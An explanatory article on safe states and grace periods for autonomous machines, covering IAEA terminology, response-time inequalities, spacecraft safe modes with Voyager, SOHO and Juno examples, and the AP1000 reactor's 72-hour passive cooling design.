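# How long autonomous systems can stay safe without an operator

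## What a safe state with a known duration is

Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurised water reactor, can keep itself safely shut down for 72 hours after an accident with no operator action and no power from the grid or the site's ordinary generators, according to a design document that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has quoted. After that, other equipment may have to take over.

Engineers design many machines to enter a safe state when something breaks or when nobody answers a call for instructions. In that state the machine does no unacceptable harm, and it can stay there for a stated time without human help. People have to arrive before the time is up, with whatever the machine needs for the next period. Spacecraft do this when they lose contact with the ground, and insulin pumps, driverless cars and drones each have a version. People who run AI agents (software built on an AI model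 that takes a series of actions through tools with little human direction) now have to ask whether an agent can have a safe state too. The plan depends on how long the machine can wait and how long people take to come, and neither figure is much use without the conditions under which it holds.

### Safe states, fail-safe parts and grace periods

Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear engineering. By the late 1980s people in the industry were calling new reactor designs "passive" or "inherently safe", usually with no definition and sometimes with contradictory ones. In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear technology, gathered specialists at Västerås in Sweden to settle what the words meant. Two more meetings of consultants led to the IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The report used a "sanity test"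 that ruled out any definition under which Three Mile Island or Chernobyl could have been called inherently safe the day before its accident.

They wrote of a "safe condition" but, oddly, never defined a safe state. In the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a reactor is in a safe state when its chain reaction cannot sustain itself and the basic safety functions can stay stable "for a long time". The international standards body ISO's 2013 definition, which appears in the *Safe State* entry of the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, is close to circular: "state of the process when safety is achieved". The entry's notes are more useful. According to one, a state that is safe for one purpose can raise the odds of a different accident.

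For machines in general, a safe state is a condition in which the system does no unacceptable harm, given stated hazards and surroundings. A stationary car, for example, is in a safe state in a car park but not on a level crossing.

*Fail-safe* is a narrower term. The IAEA defines a component or system as fail-safe with respect to a given failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. According to the trade site Nuclear Street, the valves that start the AP1000's safety systems move to their protective positions when they lose power, which makes them fail-safe with respect to a power cut. A valve with a seized stem would not move in the same power cut, so a valve can be called fail-safe only with respect to particular failures. The word "directly" also excludes safety provided by other equipment. If a cooling pump breaks and a second pump starts, the first pump is not fail-safe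 with respect to that breakdown, however dependable the second one is.

The *grace period* is the time after an incident or accident during which, in the 1991 wording, "a safety function is ensured without the necessity of personnel action". The term applies equally well to a reactor, a spacecraft or an insulin pump. Putting a number on a grace period requires specifying which accidents it covers and how much harm is too much. A reactor with three days of grace after a loss of power may have a different grace period after an earthquake that cracks its water tank. For a reactor, the harm limit is a radiation dose outside the plant. The accidents covered and the harm limit both depend on the design, the site and the licensing regime, so the 1991 definition gives no figures.

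A grace period is also a minimum, because it is time that people can count on, but people who quote one do not always state it that way. Westinghouse's own material on the AP1000 says the reactor needs no human intervention "for up to 72 hours", which would also be true of a plant that stayed safe for only ten minutes. An interview in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) gives the figure for the same reactor as "at least 72 hours", and only this wording describes a grace period. The IAEA gives a typical range of 20 minutes to 12 hours, so three days is long for the industry.

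In 1991 the IAEA advised against using the catchphrase "walkaway safe". Its users had never meant that staff could actually walk away after an accident, but the public might reasonably think so. The phrase was also unnecessary, because the grace period is already the time the plant can do without its staff. The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) repeated the advice, defining "walk away safe" as relying on passive systems for an indefinite time. The phrase doesn't specify how many hours the plant stays safe, which accidents the claim covers or what limit on harm applies, so nobody can check the claim.

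The wording on the grace period has barely changed in three decades. Almost the only change is that "event" has replaced "incident/accident". The meaning of "passive", however, has drifted. The 2023 volume has no entry for "fail-safe" because safety terms were not its focus.

### What a passive system has to supply for itself

A *passive* component or system, in the 1991 sense, works without external power, signals or forces. It relies on natural laws, the properties of its materials and energy stored inside it. Everything else is *active*. Passivity is a weaker property than inherent safety, which comes from removing a hazard. For example, a plant with nothing combustible in it cannot catch fire. A passive system leaves the hazard in place and protects against it, and can still fail if it cracks, jams or is sabotaged.

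To enter a safe state and stay there, a machine needs a trigger, a force that makes the change, and the means to continue in the new state. A fire door has all three. An electromagnet holds the door open until a power cut or a smoke alarm stops the current, which is the trigger. A spring then pulls the door shut, and a latch keeps it shut. The IAEA calls a component or system passive if it meets all these needs itself, and active if any of them has to be met from outside. Oriani (2012), in slides for Westinghouse, used a similar list to promote the AP1000 as a plant that "self-actuates" and is "self sustained" and "self contained".

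Few systems are self-contained all the way through, so the drafters described four categories, from the most passive to the least.

| Category | What the system may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No outside signal or power, no moving parts, no moving fluid | The metal cladding that seals nuclear fuel |
| B | As A, but a fluid may move | Water that circulates by natural convection through a heat exchanger in a pool |
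| C | As B, but mechanical parts may move | A pressurised tank that empties into the reactor through a check valve |
| D | As C, but an outside signal may start the process | Control rods that fall by gravity when the trip logic releases them |

Category D has three conditions. The energy to start the process must come from a store, such as a battery or a tank of compressed gas, and not from running machinery. Valves may act only once, and a person may not start the process.

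The IAEA's 2023 volume relaxes that last rule by describing a passive system as one that starts "automatically or manually", although it still refers readers to the 1991 text for the categories. The older rule is better for assessing grace periods, because a system that needs someone to press a button provides no grace period until they do.

The meaning of "passive" has changed in a second way. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a passive component as one that "has no moving part", but allows exceptions for very reliable parts. The 1991 drafters had considered the no-moving-parts test and dropped it. They thought that whether a part moves, and how often it breaks, were separate matters from whether it needs anything from outside. A check valve, which the flow itself pushes open or shut, clearly falls in category C under their definition, while the 2022 glossary lists it among the components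 that need special consideration.

The IAEA stated plainly that passivity is different from reliability, and that a system lower on the scale than category A may be more desirable. Active controls also let operators adjust a system much more precisely, which they may badly want to do during an accident. Passivity removes two causes of failure, the absence of an operator and the loss of power, and these matter most for a machine that has to wait alone.

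### Grace period against response time

Knowing how long a machine can wait settles nothing until somebody knows how long help takes. Call the second quantity the *response time*, R. It has four parts: the time people need to notice that something is wrong (t₁), to work out what (t₂), to bring the staff, parts, power or water that the problem calls for (t₃), and to restore control (t₄). With G for the grace period and m for a safety margin, the basic condition is

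G > R + m, where R = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄

The nearest official wording is the IAEA's definition of a "controlled state", which the plant can maintain "for a time sufficient to implement provisions to reach a safe state". The IAEA reserves "safe state" in its glossary for the stable condition the plant reaches afterwards. In the broader usage that suits other machines, a controlled state is itself a safe state with a grace period.

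R is measured from the failure, not from the alarm. A fault that goes unnoticed for ten hours uses up ten hours of the grace period, and if a machine fails silently, the whole period can pass before anyone begins to respond. Shortening t₁ with a better alarm is worth as much as adding the same number of hours to G, and is often cheaper.

Response times vary, though, and an average hides the cases that do the damage. The more useful form of the condition asks how likely it is that help comes too late, and sets a ceiling ε on that chance:

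P(R > G) ≤ ε

The two forms can give different answers, as in this invented example. Suppose noticing takes 2 hours on average, diagnosis 4, mobilisation 18 and restoration 12. The average response then takes 36 hours, half of a 72-hour grace period, which looks comfortable. Suppose also that the standard deviations are 1, 2, 8 and 6 hours. If the delays are independent and their total follows a normal curve, the total has a standard deviation of about 10 hours, and the response exceeds the grace period roughly once in 4,500 events.

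Now suppose the delays rise and fall together, which is the natural assumption when the flood that caused the failure has also closed the road and cut the telephone lines. With the same averages and grace period as before, the standard deviation grows to 17 hours, and help arrives too late about once in 60 events. Both figures are probably too optimistic, because real delays run long far more often than they run short by the same amount.

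G is also uncertain. Designers usually calculate it on pessimistic assumptions, so that the stated figure is towards the low end of how long the machine would actually stay safe. This works only for the accidents the designers considered.

### Staged support

*Staged support* is help that planners arrange in steps, each of which must be working before the previous one runs out. The first step might be a portable generator, the second a steady supply of fuel for it, and the third permanent repairs some weeks later.

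The condition is the same inequality again, applied at each handover. Measure every time from the original failure. If the support at step n can last until time Eₙ, and the next step begins working at time Sₙ₊₁, then planners need

Sₙ₊₁ + m < Eₙ for every n, with E₀ = G

until somebody has lasting control. In the AP1000's case the first handover comes at 72 hours. After that, NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* has active equipment refilling the passive systems or removing the heat directly, and the interview in Nuclear Plant Journal puts the plant's electrical need by then at only about 28 kilowatts. A small need like that helps with the inequality, since it shortens the list of things that people have to find and move.

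Each handover can also fail. If three handovers each have a 99% chance of happening in time, and their failures are independent, all three will happen in time about 97% of the time. Assuming independence is again optimistic, because a blocked road that delays the generator will probably delay its fuel too.

### States that physics holds and states that computation holds

Two machines with the same stated grace period can depend on very different things to stay safe during it. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, describes two ways to stop an electric motor. "Safe Torque Off" cuts the power that lets the motor produce force. Once the motor has coasted to rest, no controller has to do anything to keep it harmless, though a hoist also needs a brake to stop its load from dropping. "Safe Stop 1" slows the motor at a controlled rate before cutting the power, so safety during the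 slowdown depends on a controller that is still running and working correctly.

Some machines never get past that phase. The ISO notes in the IADC Lexicon allow for safe states that exist only while something controls the process continuously, for a short time or indefinitely. A helicopter hovering on autopilot is in such a state. It is out of everybody's way, but only while a computer corrects its position many times a second.

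A safe state held by physics or stored energy ends when a tank empties, a battery drains or a pool boils away, and an engineer can calculate the rate beforehand and measure the level during operation. A state that depends on computation needs stored energy too, but it also needs working sensors, a working processor and a program that gives an acceptable output for every input it receives during that time. Any of these can fail in the first minute without any measured level falling first. A battery that can power the autopilot for 40 minutes therefore sets only an upper limit on the grace period, and somebody still has to show that the program will give acceptable outputs for the full 40 minutes.

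Category D lies between the two, and reactor designers use it often. Control rods that fall when the trip logic releases them need a correct signal only once, at the start. Gravity then pulls them in, and a later failure of the logic doesn't lift them back out.

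## Spacecraft safe modes, from the 1970s to 2026

A spacecraft's safe state depends mostly on computation, whereas gravity keeps a reactor's control rods in place once they have dropped. Solar panels supply power only while they face the Sun, and on most craft a computer has to keep them facing it, using sensors to find the Sun and thrusters or spinning wheels to turn the craft. Since the 1970s engineers have nevertheless made safe states last for days or weeks on spacecraft that nobody can visit.

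### Why distance forced the design

In September 2014 controllers found that Dawn, a NASA asteroid probe, had entered safe mode after radiation disabled its ion engine. A signal took 53 minutes to reach the craft and return, according to a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Chandra in safe mode*. The main antenna was also unavailable, so the team had to use a weaker one. At that distance, controllers could not get a command to a spacecraft in time to stop a fault that drains its battery in half an hour. Signals to Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, now take most of a day each way.

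The wait for a contact is often longer than the signal delay. Missions share a small number of large ground antennas, and a craft cruising without trouble may go days between contacts. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey) assumed one four-hour contact every three days for a proposed Mars orbiter. A craft that fails just after such a contact uses up nearly three days of its grace period before anyone on Earth can know. During a solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between the Earth and the craft, the gap can last for weeks. The Parker Solar Probe is out of contact during many of its close passes of the Sun, when a pointing error would do the most damage.

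Controllers therefore cannot handle the first minutes, or sometimes the first days, of an emergency. The spacecraft has to protect itself and stay reachable until they can work on it.

### Entering safe mode, step by step

Pujari and colleagues describe a craft in safe mode as "power positive, thermally stable, and commandable by ground operators". Power positive means that the panels supply at least as much electricity as the craft uses. Reaching this state takes several steps. The European rules for them are in *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, 2025), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry.

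Onboard software first detects problems by comparing temperatures, voltages and pointing with set limits. It then tries repairs, such as repeating a command or switching to a spare unit, starting with the smallest. Under the standard, a craft may enter safe mode only if the problem affects a function critical to the whole system. The software does not respond to a single bad reading, because every false alarm interrupts the mission.

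The craft then puts itself into a known configuration. It switches off its instruments and other nonessential equipment, and it may restart its computer. ECSS does not allow safe mode to rely on values left over from the previous mode, since the fault may have corrupted them. The craft may still keep some saved data, such as the Earth's expected position. Once the transition has begun, only high-priority commands that go straight to the hardware may interrupt it.

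Next the spacecraft turns so that its solar panels get sunlight and its parts stay neither too hot nor too cold. It also has to get a radio signal to Earth. Many craft use a broad-beam antenna, which carries data slowly but works even when the pointing is poor. The first transmissions must identify the mode, and both the live data and a stored record must include the reason for entering it.

The craft then waits with its fault protection running, so it can still respond if another unit fails. It does not resume normal operations by itself, because ECSS puts recovery from safe mode under ground control. Controllers read the record, isolate the suspect unit and command the craft to resume. The craft must then complete the return without further help, which saves a lot of time when each exchange with the ground takes an hour.

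### The command-loss timer

A broken radio receiver is hard for a spacecraft to detect, because the rest of the craft may be working perfectly. The only symptom on board is that no commands arrive, which also happens when controllers have nothing to send.

Engineers give the craft a *command-loss timer*, which resets with every valid command. If the timer runs out, the craft acts as though the fault were on board and tries to restore contact. ECSS requires such a timeout and lets controllers change its length. The response may involve only reconfiguring the radio, or it may involve recovering the whole craft.

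On the two Voyager probes, the routine switches through the spare parts of the receiving equipment until a command gets through. If that fails repeatedly, the craft starts a stored backup programme so that some of the mission can go on without commands. In April 1978, a false alarm triggered the routine on Voyager 2 because its operators had sent nothing for about a week. The timer ran out and the craft switched to its backup receiver, which could no longer follow changes in the frequency of the incoming signal. The routine later switched back to the main receiver, which worked briefly and then failed for good. When the timer ran out again, it saved the mission by returning the craft to the backup receiver, and controllers learned to calculate the exact frequency that the receiver could pick up.

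Choosing its length involves two limits. If L is the length of the timer, C the longest planned gap in contact, A the time for which the craft can do without contact, and r the time needed to switch equipment and bring help, then

C < L and L + r < A

A timer shorter than C will run out during an expected gap. If the timer is too long, a real receiver fault goes unattended until too little time remains to deal with it. For deep-space missions, the standard's typical value for A in normal operation is the longest solar conjunction plus 10 days. If C equals that conjunction, the timer has to run out within the extra 10 days and leave enough of them for the switching and the repair.

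Engineers can let a short timer run out during a long gap in contact, but the craft must then survive the response every time, and a response meant to protect the craft can itself endanger it. STEREO-B, a NASA solar observatory, had a timer that reset the whole craft after 72 hours without contact, to protect it from a broken radio. A solar conjunction was going to cut off contact for much longer, so the team tested the reset beforehand by letting the timer run out. They lost contact just after the reset, and NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* lists the craft under that date, 1 October 2014.

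### How long the European standard asks a craft to wait

ECSS defines safe mode as a mode that guarantees the craft's safety, can be sustained by the craft itself "for a specified period of time", and gives controllers permanent communications for the recovery. ECSS adds in a note that this period must be "significantly longer than the ground reaction time". This is the basic condition that the grace period must exceed the response time, but the note doesn't give a figure for the margin.

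A craft enters *survival mode*, the level below, when it cannot reach the conditions for safe mode, for instance because several units have failed or a solar flare has blinded its star sensors. It must be able to stay in survival mode for a period chosen by the same rule as for safe mode, but without permanent communications. The craft may be unable to hold a fixed attitude, and the radio link may be intermittent or carry no data, which can make recovery extremely complex. If controllers have left automatic return enabled, the craft keeps trying to return to safe mode.

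The two periods are nominally the same length, but r in the inequality above is much larger in survival mode because diagnosis is slow when messages get through only occasionally. Mission planners who choose one figure for both modes should base it on the slower recovery.

The standard's annex of mission constants defines each constant, including how long safe mode must last, the timeout for missing commands and the time controllers need for a recovery, but it gives no example values. Each mission has to choose its own. The only real guidance is a note in the main text, which recommends that safe mode on deep-space missions last at least as long as the longest solar conjunction plus 10 days. If the longest conjunction blocks contact for two weeks, the craft should be able to stay in safe mode for at least 24 days.

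It makes sense for this rule to treat the conjunction separately, because its length is fixed by astronomy and controllers can do nothing until it ends. The 10 days cover everything people have to do once contact is possible again. ECSS gives no derivation for the 10 days, though, and whether they are enough depends on how long recoveries take.

The standard also grades how much a craft can do by itself when nothing is wrong.

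| Level | What the craft can do without live control |
|---|---|
| E1 | Little beyond stored commands for safety; controllers run normal operations in real time |
| E2 | Carry out a schedule that controllers planned and loaded |
| E3 | Adapt its operations to events, using procedures stored on board |
| E4 | Replan the mission to meet goals |
| D1 | Store essential data after a ground outage or a failure |
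| D2 | Store all mission data |

A spacecraft's autonomy level doesn't determine how long its safe mode lasts. An E4 craft can replan its own observations but still has to stop and wait when a critical function fails, and an E1 craft in deep space may need to wait just as long.

### The record of 240 safe-mode events

Travis Imken of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and colleagues compiled data on how long controllers take to recover a craft from safe mode. The data cover 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary craft, beginning with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. For each entry, they recorded when it happened, its root cause, the timeline of the recovery and facts about the mission. Pujari and colleagues later sorted the entries by destination, mission size, phase of flight and type of cause.

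They fitted the intervals between events, and the recovery times, with a *Weibull distribution*, a curve that engineers often use for failures. The chance that a wait T exceeds some time t is

P(T > t) = exp[−(t/θ)^β]

The scale θ stretches or shrinks the curve in time. The shape β determines whether the wait becomes more or less likely to end as it goes on. When β equals 1, the chance of the wait ending doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted, and the distribution is exponential.

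For the time between safing events, the fit gave a shape of β = 0.867 and a scale of θ = 227.9 days, with an average of about 245 days. Because the shape is below 1, the daily risk of a new event falls as time passes since the last one. For recovery times, the fit gave β = 1.144 and θ = 59.0 hours, with an average of about 56 hours. Pujari (2018) pointed out in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* that because this shape is above 1, the chance of completing a recovery rises with each passing day.

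Suppose that a craft can stay in safe mode for 72 hours. The chance that its recovery takes longer is

P(T > 72) = exp[−(72/59.0)^1.144] = exp(−1.255) ≈ 0.285

Three days without an operator is a long time for a reactor, but designing an interplanetary probe to stay safe for only that long would be reckless, because more than one recovery in four would come too late.

Pujari and colleagues also fitted a mixture of two Weibull curves, which matched the recovery times better even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The main curve in the mixture resembles the single curve. The other, with a weight of 5%, describes a narrow group of recoveries that took about nine days. Choosing between the single curve and the mixture makes little difference at three days, but it matters for the longer periods a designer would consider.

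| Grace period | Chance of a longer recovery, single curve | Chance of a longer recovery, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 28.5% | 25.5% |
| 7 days | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| 10 days | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On either curve, the 10 days in the ECSS recommendation look reasonable if they are counted from when controllers learn of the problem. Pujari and colleagues treat the delay before discovery as a separate input to their simulation, so the recovery figures appear to leave it out. With one contact every three days, a fault just after a contact leaves controllers about seven of the ten days, which raises the chance of recovering the spacecraft too late to between 4% and 6%.

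Their simulation of a six-year Mars mission added this delay and 12 hours to restore normal operations. At the 99.7th percentile, a single outage lasted 12.6 to 17.7 days, depending on the model. These outages include all the time until normal operations resume, but controllers usually have the craft under control well before then.

The fits support only limited conclusions. The analysts assumed that one safe-mode event never sets off another, that all the events came from one population, and that each was independent of the rest. Their own data cast doubt on the single population, because recoveries on one existing Mars mission averaged 76 hours, about 20 hours more than the figure for the whole set. The analysts also discarded Galileo's recovery times and could not find some of the others. For three Mars landers and one failed Mars orbiter, the data cover only the cruise to Mars. The last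 row of the table is uncertain because the nine-day group can contain only about a dozen events.

Recovery times are also biased in two opposite directions. A team that knows its craft is in no danger may take a weekend off or wait for a convenient contact, so some recoveries were long only because nothing was urgent. These make the risk look larger than it is. But a craft that never recovers has no recovery time, so a table of recovery times cannot show how often safe mode fails altogether, which is the figure a designer would most want.

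Later work has relied on these data or simplified them further. *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026) uses an exponential distribution set by one number that the designer chooses, the time within which 95% of recoveries finish. On the single JPL curve, this would be about 6.4 days. Because that curve's shape parameter is so close to 1, the simplification loses little accuracy, although no exponential curve can reproduce a cluster at nine days.

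A spacecraft can also stay safe while its mission fails. Probes with electric engines have to thrust for weeks or months at a time, and they can't do so in safe mode. Designers therefore calculate a second limit, the longest outage after which the craft can still reach its destination. *One Neural Operator for Re-planning Low-Thrust Cislunar Transfers after Thrust Outages* (Pilav, 2026) gives this limit as 28 days at any point for Dawn. Psyche, another NASA asteroid probe, had to tolerate outages of 10 days at any time and 22 days during a solar conjunction.

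In April 2025 a single anomaly stopped Psyche from thrusting for 76 days, more than three times the longer of its two limits. Psyche has since flown past Mars on its way to the asteroid, so the requirement was evidently a minimum and the real trajectory could tolerate a longer outage at that point. The JPL fits describe recovery from safe mode, not loss of thrust, so they are not directly comparable with this outage. Still, a planner who sized the margin from the fitted curve alone would have treated an outage of that length as practically impossible.

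### Juno, Viking 1 and SOHO

Juno, a solar-powered NASA craft in orbit around Jupiter, entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, about an hour before its 71st close approach to the planet and again 45 minutes after it. Both times, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), the craft rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna towards Earth. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. Early signs suggested that radiation was the cause, since the craft was crossing Jupiter's most intense belts.

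Five days later the team had restored high-rate communications and was running diagnostics on the flight software. By then Juno had entered safe mode unexpectedly four times since reaching Jupiter in 2016, and it recovered full capability each time. The two entries in 2025 came less than two hours apart and probably had the same cause, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption in the statistics above that events are independent.

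The Viking 1 lander, which had stood on the surface of Mars since 1976, drew its power from decaying plutonium and needed neither sunlight nor a particular attitude to keep working. In November 1982, by the usual account, controllers sent new software to improve the charging of its ageing batteries. The commands overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and nobody heard from it again. Its power and temperature may have been fine for a long time afterwards, but it could no longer receive help, so a safe state could only delay its loss.

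The loss of SOHO, a solar observatory run by ESA and NASA, began with commands as well. On the night of 24 June 1998, the spacecraft dropped into its emergency Sun-pointing mode three times. A joint investigation board found nothing wrong with the craft itself. Operators had changed some command sequences to reduce wear on the gyroscopes, which measure how fast the craft is turning, and the new versions contained two mistakes. One set off a false alarm, and the other left a gyroscope needed in emergencies switched off.

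While trying to recover the craft, the operators saw that two gyroscopes disagreed and switched off the working one, thinking it was faulty. SOHO then fired its thrusters to correct a rotation that did not exist. It began to spin, and its solar panels turned away from the Sun. According to the board, the team had not taken enough time to assess the craft before starting the recovery. Engineers located SOHO by radar in July and had it pointing at the Sun again in September.

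The emergency mode gave the operators time that they did not use. A longer grace period would probably have made no difference, because the error was in the diagnosis (t₂ in the response-time sum) and the operators had rushed themselves. On both SOHO and Viking 1, people undid the safe state, although on SOHO a mistake in an earlier command had already weakened it.

The current ECSS rules forbid any command that could cause the loss of the mission if it runs at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration. They also require automatic entry into safe mode to be on by default, with a deliberate procedure to disable it, such as one command to unlock the function and another to turn it off. These rules protect well against accidental errors, but less well against commands that operators send intentionally after misreading the situation.

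NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in November 2006 through a combination of operator error and the craft's own protective response. Some months earlier, controllers had written data to the wrong place in its memory, and the error eventually drove a solar panel against its stop. The craft responded by entering a protective mode. A NASA review board concluded that the attitude it adopted had exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, both batteries ran down, and a badly pointed antenna kept the craft from reporting any of it. Nobody had programmed the response to check that the attitude was safe for the batteries. ECSS now requires safe mode to reach a stable safe condition from any possible initial condition, so designers have to test attitudes and temperatures that a craft would reach only after an earlier fault.

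## Reactors designed to need no operator for 72 hours, from 1988

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. When uranium atoms split, they leave fragments, most of them radioactive, which keep giving off heat after the chain reaction has stopped. This *decay heat* starts at about 6% of full power, falls to about 1% within two hours and then declines very slowly. Nobody can turn it off, and in 2011 it melted fuel at Fukushima even though the reactors there had shut down as intended.

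Ordinary reactors remove decay heat with pumps, most of which need electricity. In the late 1980s Westinghouse and the US utilities began work on reactors that would remove it with gravity, evaporation and stored water. The AP600 came first, and the AP1000 is its larger successor. How long they can stay safe without an operator depends mostly on how much water they store and where.

### An AP1000 without power, hour by hour

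Westinghouse's *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout* describes a blackout in which the grid fails and the standby diesel generators don't start. Within a minute, the control rods are in the core. The steam generators, which normally take heat from the reactor, begin to run low on water, and the falling level triggers the passive cooling system at about two minutes.

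Valves open a path from the core to a heat exchanger, a bundle of tubes inside a large tank of water. The tank is inside the containment, the sealed steel vessel around the reactor, and sits higher than the core. Hot water rises from the core into the tubes, cools, becomes denser and sinks back. This *natural circulation* continues without a pump as long as the tubes are cooler than the core.

For the next few hours the tank inside the containment vessel warms up. The used-fuel pool, whose own pumps have stopped, starts to boil after three hours, and water flows into it by gravity from a neighbouring pit. After five hours the tank boils too, and steam begins to fill the containment vessel.

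At six hours, instruments detect that the steel containment vessel needs cooling and open valves under another tank, on the roof of the surrounding concrete building. Water from the roof tank runs down the outside of the vessel. Steam condenses on the inside, and its heat passes through the steel and evaporates the water into air rising through the gap between the vessel and the concrete. The condensed steam runs down the inner wall to a gutter, which returns it to the tank it came from.

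By hour 36 the plant has reached what Westinghouse calls safe shutdown. The design document published by the NRC gives a target coolant temperature of 420°F (about 216°C). Operators of older plants would go on to *cold shutdown*, with the coolant depressurised and below its boiling point. The passive heat exchanger can't cool the reactor that far, because it transfers heat to water that is itself boiling.

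The NRC's commissioners had already accepted 420°F or below as a safe and stable condition for passive plants, according to Taylor (1996), in *Policy and Key Technical Issues Pertaining to the Westinghouse AP600*. Taylor, who headed the agency's staff, still preferred cold shutdown because the reactor then holds less energy. The AP1000 therefore spends its grace period in a state that the regulator accepts but that holds more energy than cold shutdown.

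Several valves have to move before any of this works. The table combines a list from the NRC with the description in *AP1000*, a Westinghouse conference paper (Gaio, 2008).

| Equipment | Main use | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| Valves for the heat exchanger and the gutter | Blackout | Air-operated valves that go to the safe position if the air supply fails |
| Drain valves under the roof tank | Blackout or pipe break | Air on some valves, electric motors on others |
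| Two core makeup tanks | Smaller pipe breaks | Air-operated valves open, then hot water or steam from the reactor pushes the cold water out |
| Two accumulators | Large pipe breaks | Compressed nitrogen pushes water through check valves once reactor pressure falls below 700 psi |
| Depressurisation valves, stages 1 to 3 | Pipe break | Battery-powered motors |
| Depressurisation valves, stage 4, and injection from the tank in the containment | Pipe break | An explosive charge opens each valve |

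Pipe breaks require more equipment because the reactor is losing water as well as power. The tank inside the containment can refill the reactor by gravity, but only after the depressurisation valves have lowered the pressure. Batteries power the instruments and control logic in every case. Most of this equipment belongs in category D, the least passive of the four categories on the IAEA's scale.

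### How much water three days take

A standard approximation, named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives the decay heat P at t seconds after shutdown as

P(t) = 0.0622 P₀ [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's full thermal power and T is the time it had been running, also in seconds. Adding up the heat from shutdown to time t gives the energy released:

E(t) = (0.0622 P₀ / 0.8) [t^0.8 + T^0.8 − (t + T)^0.8]

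Gaio gives the AP1000's thermal power as 3,400 MW. Suppose the reactor had run for a year. To convert the energy to a mass of water, assume each kilogram absorbs 2.5 megajoules as it warms up and evaporates.

| Time after shutdown | Decay heat, share of full power | Decay heat | Energy released so far | Water evaporated so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 34 MW | 0.16 TJ | 60 tonnes |
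| 1 day | 0.44% | 15 MW | 1.8 TJ | 710 tonnes |
| 2 days | 0.36% | 12 MW | 2.9 TJ | 1,180 tonnes |
| 3 days | 0.32% | 11 MW | 3.9 TJ | 1,570 tonnes |
| 7 days | 0.24% | 8 MW | 7.1 TJ | 2,850 tonnes |

Over three days, evaporation would therefore have to remove roughly 4 terajoules of heat, which takes about 1,600 tonnes of water. The roof tank is usually said to hold about 750,000 US gallons, or 2,800 tonnes. If all of it evaporated and the formula were exact, the tank would last about a week, more than twice as long as Westinghouse claims.

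Part of the difference arises because the formula slightly underestimates the decay heat. Westinghouse puts it at 1% of full power after two hours and 0.5% after 36, while the formula gives 0.86% and 0.39%. If the heat stays that much higher throughout, the three-day requirement rises to between 1,900 and 2,000 tonnes.

Water can also run off the steel without cooling it much. According to a passage of the AP1000's design document that the NRC has published, the water does not completely wet the steel, so the analysts modelled wet and dry areas separately. A kilogram that runs off the bottom after warming by 50°C has absorbed less than a tenth of the heat it would have absorbed by evaporating. The tank drains by gravity through pipes set at different heights, so the flow is strongest at the start, when the decay heat is greatest, but it doesn't exactly match the rate at which water can evaporate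 from the steel. The designers also had to allow for a large pipe break, which fills the containment with steam in the first minutes instead of after five hours.

Some of the heat never reaches the roof water. The formula gives about 0.55 terajoules for the first five hours, and nearly all of that warms the tank inside the containment. The moving air also removes some heat. In an ordinary blackout the grace period is therefore probably much longer than 72 hours, but the claimed figure has to be based on how long the plant would last in the worst accident its designers had to consider.

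### Where the number 72 came from

The 72-hour figure comes from the utilities that might have bought the plants. During the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, led the drafting of common requirements for new reactors. According to Gaio, a passive design had to reach safe shutdown and stay there for 72 hours without operator action after a *design-basis event*, an accident that regulations require a plant to withstand. An "evolutionary" design, meaning an improved version of existing plants, had to give operators 30 minutes before they needed to act to protect the core.

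At some plants, operators have less than 30 minutes to respond to a fault. Gaio compares the AP1000 with Watts Bar, a conventional plant in Tennessee, where operators have 15 minutes to respond when a tube breaks in a steam generator. The AP1000 needs no operator action for the same fault.

Gaio explains the large gap between the two requirements by arguing that more should be expected from designs that don't have to follow existing models. That is a reason to ask for much more than 30 minutes, but not for 72 hours in particular. NRC staff later treated 72 hours as a settled requirement. For example, the tank inside the containment should be able to work for at least 72 hours without a refill, a rule the NRC traces to the utilities' document and to its own papers about it. None of these accounts explains why the utilities chose 72 hours rather than 48 or 96.

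Decay heat doesn't explain the choice of 72 hours either, because it falls smoothly past the end of the third day. By the formula above, a fourth day would take about 360 tonnes more water, slightly less than the third. Three days may have seemed long enough to bring in equipment and short enough for the water to fit on a roof, but this is a guess. The European rule for deep-space probes, by contrast, is at least partly based on something outside the design, the length of a solar conjunction.

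### The dispute over hour 73

Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP600 in June 1992. It had decided not to qualify the plant's diesel generators, which would have meant proving that they could survive events such as earthquakes and hurricanes. The safety case therefore couldn't rely on them, so something else had to take over after 72 hours.

According to Taylor, Westinghouse proposed to bring in portable pumps and generators, fans, bottled air for the control room and supplies of water, which staff would attach to connections built into the plant. Suppliers identified in advance would provide the equipment. Westinghouse calculated that the water inside the containment would not need topping up for about 30 days, but the water running down the outside would need it sooner.

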